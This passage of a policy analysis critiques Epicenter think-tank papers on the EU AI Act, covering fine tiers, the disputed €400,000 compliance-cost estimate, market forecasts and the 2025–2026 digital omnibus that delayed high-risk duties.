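Năsulea and Wang write that fines range from €35 million or 7% of global revenue down to €7.5 million or 1.5%. The upper figures, which apply to banned practices, match Article 99, but the lowest tier, for giving authorities incorrect information, is €7.5 million or 1%. The 1.5% figure comes from the political agreement of December 2023. Năsulea and Wang also place the rules on general-purpose models in "Title VIII-A", a heading from a draft, although the final Act has them in Chapter V.

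These are small errors, but the chapter also leaves out the tier of fines that matters most to makers of high-risk systems, which is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with €10 million in turnover that breaches its high-risk duties therefore faces a fine of at most €300,000, though authorities can also order its product off the market. Only firms that break the rules pay these penalties, so the chapter is wrong to say that the penalties make "adherence to the regulation a costly endeavor".

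The July 2025 briefing by Sánchez de la Cruz is further out of date. It calls the Act "forthcoming" and "proposed", describes the rules for general-purpose models as proposed amendments, and refers to the "planned establishment" of the EU's AI Office, which already existed. Epicenter's own report had described the Act as adopted law five months before the briefing. The Act had been in force since 1 August 2024 and its bans had applied since February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The rules for general-purpose models took effect less than a month after the briefing.

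The mistake affects one of the briefing's arguments. Sánchez de la Cruz predicts that more than 30 national agencies will enforce the Act unevenly, as happened with the GDPR. The fear is reasonable for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise. But under the final Act, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

### The €400,000 small business

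The chapter's only estimate of compliance costs is that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system, or about 4% of its turnover. The estimate comes from Mueller's 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, announced in the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller expressed the cost as about 40% of the firm's profits, which implies a profit margin of 10%.

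Mueller took his figures from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two partners for the Commission. CEPS suspects that he simply added its top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. A quality management system is the set of procedures and records a firm uses to control its products.

The €400,000 is therefore the first-year cost of one product under the 2021 draft, for a firm that has no quality system and pays the highest estimated price. At CEPS's lower set-up estimate of €193,000, the first year would cost €264,400, or 2.6% of revenue, and maintenance in later years would cost 0.7%. CEPS adds that a firm pays the full amount only if it starts from nothing, and that the cost falls for later products.

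The Commission also told Tech Monitor that the figure was an expert's maximum for companies with 100 employees, based on the medical devices sector. It called this a "truly exceptional case" because most such companies already have quality systems. Haataja and Bryson point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) that the Commission's impact assessment and the study behind it are separate documents, and that the Commission deliberately left some of the study's costs out of its assessment. The Center for Data Innovation apparently missed this when it credited the figure to the EU's impact assessment, which gave the number an official authority it did not have.

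Mueller reasonably replied that if established companies already have quality systems and new ones do not, the cost falls on the newcomers, as a critic of the law would expect. Barczentewicz and Mueller added that the Commission had counted costs to existing businesses but ignored the businesses that would never start. The €400,000 figure is believable as an upper limit for a start-up entering a high-risk field, but it is a poor guide to what a typical small firm would pay.

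Năsulea and Wang keep the words "up to" but give none of these assumptions. Two sentences later, they cite the CEPS rebuttal for its point that only a small share of AI investment is high-risk, but they don't mention that the same page also argues that Mueller's costs for small firms are "too high". To their credit, they leave his €31 billion estimate out of their text. According to CEPS, he reached it by applying a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment, although CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk.

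Estimates from the consultancy Intellera (2022) were even further apart. It modelled one small or medium-sized firm in several scenarios, and the estimated cost ranged from €229,444, or 1.0% of revenue, to €3.98 million, or 17.3%. The highest estimate is derived from the value of the whole AI market, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, while the lowest assumes help from publicly supported innovation hubs. The seventeenfold range mainly shows that nobody had measured the cost, and Intellera called for research to validate its model.

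### Markets that grow at the same rate

Năsulea and Wang also claim that AI investment is growing more slowly in the EU than elsewhere, and that the gap "underscores the challenges posed by stringent regulatory measures". They base this on forecasts from the data company Statista.

| | 2025 (€ billion) | 2030 (€ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 41.83 | 141.80 | 3.39 times |
| United States | 66.21 | 223.70 | 3.38 times |
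| China | 45.45 | 154.80 | 3.41 times |

All three grow by almost 28% a year. The gap between the EU and US markets widens from €24 billion to €82 billion only because both markets more than triple. The EU's market is 63% the size of the American one at both the start and the end of the forecast, so the figures show no European slowdown that regulation could explain.

The figures do not measure investment either. The chart is titled "AI Market Size", which normally means what customers spend on AI products. A German company that pays for an American chatbot adds to the European market without investing in a European developer. Figures for venture capital or research spending would suit the argument better and might well show Europe falling behind, but the cause would still be open to dispute. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the EU's difficulties to persistent underfunding, siloed markets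 and dependence on infrastructure from outside the EU.

### Are the risks theoretical?

Năsulea and Wang report, with evident sympathy, that critics think the systemic-risk rules confuse "theoretical risks with practical applications" and could delay useful technology such as hospital diagnostic tools. The medical example belongs to another part of the Act. A diagnostic tool usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, while the systemic-risk duties apply to the company that provides the underlying model.

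The charge that the risks are theoretical was easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unclear on how much better it is in practice at finding them. Even so, a model that is markedly better at breaking into software poses a practical risk to public security, which the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers.

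The case undermines the claim that lawmakers were regulating an imaginary problem, but it does not prove that the EU's rules work. Anthropic itself limited the release, and a supporter of Epicenter could argue that developers have their own reasons to be careful. A critic could answer that the next developer may not be careful.

Epicenter's later work also treats AI risks as real. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), which Diana Năsulea co-wrote, criticises the Commission for using the DMA to make Google open Android's deepest functions to rival AI services. The briefing calls AI systems "inherently unpredictable" and warns of "concrete and measurable security risks" if outside assistants can read screens and listen through microphones. It cites the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, when a faulty update from a reputable security company caused system failures worldwide. It proposes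 requiring cybersecurity certification before services get deep access.

The 2025 chapter relays a complaint that the risks used to justify a duty on AI developers are theoretical, but the 2026 briefing describes AI's risks as concrete when it argues against a duty on Google. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is about general-purpose models and the second is about access to phones. Both also raise a sensible concern that AI changes faster than any detailed rule. But a reader who accepts the briefing's account of unpredictable systems has good reason to want powerful models tested before release.

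### Recommendations the Act already half contains

The chapter ends with three recommendations, and the summary at the front of Stagnaro and Năsulea's collection adds regular updates and more help for small firms. None of these proposals would repeal the Act, and the version adopted in 2024 already partly meets each one.

| Epicenter's request | What the 2024 Act contains |
|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes for small firms | Every member state must set one up or share one, with free and priority access for small firms |
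| Clearer "high-risk" and "systemic risk" | Definitions, a list of uses, exemptions and Commission guidelines |
| Regular updating without a complete overhaul | A yearly review of the high-risk list, which the Commission can amend, as it can the computing threshold |
| Money and education for small firms | Training, simpler documentation and lower assessment fees, but no dedicated fund |
| More collaboration with industry and academics | An advisory forum and a scientific panel |

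The Commission's first proposal already included sandboxes, and DIGITAL SME's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement by an association of small technology firms, welcomed them the day the proposal was published. Haataja and Bryson doubted that sandboxes would help many companies. They thought start-ups in fields such as health or public safety could benefit from reusing personal data inside a sandbox, but saw little added value for others. They thought small firms would gain more from compliance software and from knowing how their duties change when a product's reach grows from 4 million people to 40 million. Epicenter's request for extra money and training fits that criticism better than its request for sandboxes.

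Regular updates would keep the law closer to the technology, but they would also add to the uncertainty that Năsulea and Wang say drives investors away, a drawback the summary doesn't mention. Barczentewicz and Mueller criticized the draft for letting the Commission change the risk categories, because firms outside the high-risk list would have to prepare in case they were added to it.

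## The 2025 push to simplify EU digital rules

The EU committed to cutting red tape well before Epicenter published its two main texts on technology. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in September 2023 to cut companies' reporting requirements by 25%, a year before the Draghi report made the economic case for simpler rules. In October 2024 EU leaders called for action on Draghi's findings and on a report about the single market by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. In their Budapest declaration the following month, they demanded a "simplification revolution". EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, traces the Commission's simplification packages to these calls.

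In January 2025 the Commission set targets for cutting administrative costs by 25% for large firms and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The policy site BST Europe puts the intended saving at €37.5 billion out of an estimated €150 billion, and attributes the plan to Draghi's advice and pressure from member states and business associations. By the summer, several governments and the heads of many large European companies were also calling for a pause in the AI Act.

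### What Epicenter asked for

In a July 2025 Epicenter briefing, Sánchez de la Cruz accuses the EU of adding new regulation while it deregulates. He asks the Commission to pause its planned digital laws, including the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would restrict manipulative website design, targeted advertising and influencer marketing, and the Digital Networks Act (DNA), which would overhaul telecoms law. He also objects to an idea then attached to the DNA, that companies such as Google and Netflix should help pay for networks. During the pause, he wants the EU to evaluate how the GDPR, DSA and DMA work in practice.

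His other proposals concern lawmaking in general. Major laws would expire unless lawmakers renewed them, and the EU would remove two rules for each new one. An independent council would audit existing burdens. He also suggests removing the "most burdensome 20%" of all EU rules, which goes well beyond a pause. He doesn't name any law he would remove, or say how the audit would treat a burdensome rule whose benefits justify it.

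Sánchez de la Cruz (2025), in *The Commission's Simplification Agenda is a Start*, repeated most of this in August. He cites a 2023 report in which CEPOS, Epicenter's Danish member, called for an EU-wide regulatory pause and estimated that combining it with reviews of existing laws could raise GDP by 1.5% to 2%. He adds a "regulatory Laffer curve", on which rules help the economy up to a point and harm it beyond that. He concludes from his research with the economist Santiago Calvo that Spain is past the peak and that excess regulation costs each resident nearly €1,470 a year.

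The Spanish figures don't fit together as he presents them. He says each extra point of regulatory complexity lowers income per person by about €160, and that Spain's complexity score fell by 12.9 points between 2015 and 2022. That fall should have raised income per person by about €2,000, but he reports that the cost of regulation rose by €1,376. A lower score may mean more complexity, but the amounts still don't match. The curve plots growth in Spanish regions against the number of regulations they enact each year, so it can't show whether any particular EU law does more harm than good.

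By October, Epicenter had published a milder paper on the DFA, *Digital Fairness Without Red Tape*. In it, Năsulea and Năsulea (2025) say the law should cover only specific gaps, with clear definitions and a review or sunset clause. They prefer better enforcement of existing consumer law. They disagree with the Commission mainly about how big the gaps are. A Commission official said at an event reported by the European Internet Forum (2026) that a 2024 review had found concrete gaps around manipulative design, addictive features and influencer marketing, practices estimated to cost consumers over €7.9 billion a year.

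### The verdict before the proposal

Two weeks before the Commission published the digital omnibus, Epicenter assessed it in *EU Digital Omnibus* (Nestoras and Mantas, 2025), part of the network's EU Regulatory Observatory series. Nestoras and Mantas predicted that the omnibus would tidy up the rules but leave every obligation in place. They called it a consolidation exercise and wanted the EU to ask whether each duty was worth its cost. Their recommendations include a single online portal for compliance, sandboxes for small firms, and audits of laws such as the AI Act every three to five years.

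Their panel of experts was more positive about the plan than their title, with its phrase "same regulatory weight". The panel gave the plan 6.55 out of 10, or 6.24 after weighting, on the series' deregulation scale, where 5 means no change. Two-thirds of the unweighted scores were between 6 and 8. (The percentages in the chart of these scores fit 27 respondents, although the paper gives 22.) Some experts feared that the European Digital Identity Wallet, a different part of the EU's digital plans, could help governments watch their citizens.

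The series later covered other subjects. In December the panel gave a score of 7.5 to a planned EU-wide company law that firms could choose instead of their national one, according to Epicenter's *The 28th Regime and Europe's Competitiveness* (2025). Epicenter's *Red Tape Neatly Folded* (April 2026) covers the environmental omnibus. Epicenter's *Briefings* page also lists papers from early 2026 on simplifying climate policy and on the quality of EU lawmaking.

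### Did Epicenter ask for a pause of the AI Act?

None of these texts contains a call for the EU to pause the AI Act. The July briefing comes closest, because Sánchez de la Cruz wrongly treated the Act as a law still to come. A reader could therefore count it as part of the "pipeline" he wanted to pause, but he named only the DFA and the DNA. In August he criticised the Act as an existing law, saying that a two-person start-up making AI tools for personalised learning might face nearly the same compliance costs as a multinational. His remedy was still a general regulatory pause. Nestoras and Mantas wanted periodic audits, which would require the Act to be in operation.

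Epicenter lists six digital briefings from June 2025 to April 2026, none of them devoted to the AI Act. In its policy papers, Epicenter was more cautious about the Act than the company heads who wanted to "stop the clock" on it, though someone may have made that request on Epicenter's behalf in a blog post or newspaper article.

### British Columbia

The July briefing's main precedent is British Columbia, which promised in 2001 to cut a third of its regulatory requirements and within three years had removed about 142,000 of 383,000, or 37%. Sánchez de la Cruz cites a 2015 study by Jones for the Mercatus Center, an American free-market research centre, and reports that the province went from stagnation to growing faster than Canada as a whole. He adds that business incorporations rose by over 60% and bankruptcies fell by more than half, but doesn't give the years for either change.

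The government that cut British Columbia's rules also cut income tax sharply in 2001. World prices for minerals and energy, which the province exports, rose strongly in the following years. In 2003 Vancouver was chosen to host the 2010 Winter Olympics, which brought a lot of construction. A province that starts from a slump is also likely to do better later whatever its government does. The briefing compares British Columbia only with the Canadian average, so it can't separate the effect of deregulation from the effects of these other factors. The August briefing's success story about Madrid has the same problem, because Sánchez de la Cruz himself says that Madrid's governments combined deregulation with significant tax cuts.

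His second example is Alberta, which had eliminated over 209,000 requirements by 2024. He reports no economic result for the province, so his evidence of success is the number of rules removed. He also claims that "only comprehensive, cross-cutting deregulation yields results", but he offers no cases where narrower reforms failed, which he would need to support the word "only".

British Columbia is much better evidence that a government can make and sustain a large cut in requirements than of what would happen if the EU relaxed the GDPR or the AI Act. The province had a minister in charge, a public count of requirements and a rule that new requirements must replace old ones. Brussels could copy those methods, though a count gives a line on a form the same weight as a safety inspection.

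### What the EU proposed and adopted

The European Commission published the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two draft laws. One of them, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would amend the AI Act. It would tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025).

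The other draft covers data and cybersecurity. *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists proposals for a narrower, company-by-company definition of personal data under the GDPR, lighter duties when people exercise some of their data rights, and a single point for reporting security incidents. The draft would also repeal a regulation on how platforms treat business users. These plans go further than Nestoras and Mantas predicted, because a narrower definition of personal data changes which data the law protects.

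Parliament and the Council took the AI draft first because most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

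The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the flexible start with fixed dates:

| High-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers' stated reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready, so firms would have had to comply without the technical guidance meant to help them.

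The delay also means that more systems can stay exempt after the high-risk duties start. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027, and later copies of the same model, could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Under the old timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the start.

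The law also requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, where the Act previously required them to ensure a sufficient level. It removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. The law also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

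The data half moved more slowly. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) described it as still under negotiation in mid-June 2026. The *AIG Newsletter* (2026) from WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce, listed an update on the digital omnibus for a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December.

### Epicenter's requests and the result

| Epicenter's request | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| Pause the DFA and DNA | Continued with both |
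| Evaluate the GDPR, DSA and DMA | Reviewed the DMA in April 2026; DSA review due in 2027; wider "fitness check" due by early 2027 |
| Sunset clauses, and two rules out for each new one | Neither is among the main changes that the Council lists for the AI omnibus |
| More regulatory sandboxes | Moved the deadline for national AI sandboxes back to August 2027 |
| Stronger enforcement at EU level | Gave the AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose provider also made the underlying model |
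| Audits of the AI Act every three to five years | Had already scheduled a review for 2029 |
| More help for small firms | Extended some of their relief to slightly larger companies |

The evaluations best match Epicenter's wishes, but several were already scheduled, including the reviews of the DMA, DSA and AI Act, according to the presentation slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The fitness check is closer to what Epicenter wanted because it will examine the cumulative effect of digital laws on competitiveness. After the DMA review, the Commission decided it was too early to amend the law, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

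Neither of the two pauses Epicenter requested happened. The DNA was on the planned agenda for the ministers' December meeting, and in March the Commission official still expected to present the DFA before the end of 2026. Epicenter's papers had not requested the biggest concession to business, the delay to the high-risk duties.

### Too much or too little

Critics of the omnibus disagree about whether it weakens the EU's rules or barely changes them. CEPS (2025), writing about the EU's earlier sustainability omnibus, proposed that simplification becomes deregulation when the EU can no longer meet the same objective on time or at the intended scale. The AI omnibus fails this test on timing, although late standards had already put the original timetable at risk. Renaissance Numérique warns that badly designed simplification can become a means of deregulation, and opposes any slowdown in the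 rules for high-risk systems.

The Good Lobby, a civil-society group critical of the simplification agenda, agrees with Epicenter that the largest companies are often the best equipped to absorb compliance costs. Epicenter uses this to argue for fewer rules, while The Good Lobby wants the EU to use the extra time to make the AI Act work for smaller competitors, researchers and civil society. The Good Lobby also welcomes the new ban on sexual deepfakes.

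Industry wanted more than a delay. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) that lawmakers should secure the postponement quickly and then review the Act's structural problems separately. It raised the concerns of machinery and medical technology companies, among others. Machinery makers got the move to sector rules they wanted, but medical device makers got only a procedure for removing overlaps. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had given itself more time.

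Nestoras and Mantas had expected much the same, and they were mostly right about the AI Act. Its core duties for high-risk systems survive, and a company that launches a new hiring tool in 2028 will face most of the requirements it would have faced in 2026. But the change is significant for people who apply for jobs or loans before then, because the protections are not yet in place.

### Epicenter on AI in 2026

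While Parliament and the Council were negotiating the AI omnibus, Epicenter's new digital briefing was the April paper by Năsulea and Năsulea on the DMA and Android. It also covers the Commission's plan to make Google share search data with competitors. Năsulea and Năsulea want the plan paused until binding privacy safeguards are in place. They also want a clause that reopens the decision when AI capabilities change significantly.

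They propose three levels of access. Ordinary app functions would be open to every developer. Access to microphones, screen reading and other deep functions would require an independently audited security certificate, and access to search data would require a privacy assessment. They say the first level needs no security conditions because these "could become barriers to entry for smaller competitors". Epicenter's own fixed-cost argument implies the same about the audit at the second level, where an assistant would have to compete with Google's. The security benefits may justify the cost of the audit, but they don't weigh that cost.

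The briefing also asks why the EU has not designated any Chinese platform as a gatekeeper, although ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been one since 2023. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, takes the opposite view of the Android plan. It says the Commission's draft is well targeted and likely to strengthen incentives to innovate.

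### Did Epicenter influence the outcome?

Epicenter's 2025 papers did not put simplification on the agenda, because EU leaders had already done so in 2024. Earlier work by its members, such as the 2023 CEPOS report, could have contributed, and Epicenter could have influenced some of the details. But it was one among many calling for simpler rules, including governments and trade associations that carried far more weight with the Commission. The overlap between Epicenter's requests and the final law is therefore weak evidence of its influence, especially since it had not asked for the law's most important change.

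A citation in an official document, a relevant meeting with officials or members of Parliament, or a consultation response whose wording the Commission adopted would be much better evidence. The 187 submissions to the public consultation on the digital fitness check, which closed in March 2026, would be a good place to look. The transparency data show no Commission meetings, but they are too old to settle the matter.

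Epicenter lists seven press items from the three weeks after the Commission published the omnibus, and none of their summaries mentions the package. Five concern a study of Greek lawmaking by its member KEFiM, which refers to Epicenter's index of EU regulatory quality, and a sixth is about the length of sentences in EU laws. In the seventh, Carlo Stagnaro, who co-edited *Digital Revival?*, answers Elon Musk's call to abolish the EU. He agrees that EU digital rules often burden innovation, but argues that many restrictions on technology come from national governments and that breaking up the Union would make fragmentation worse.
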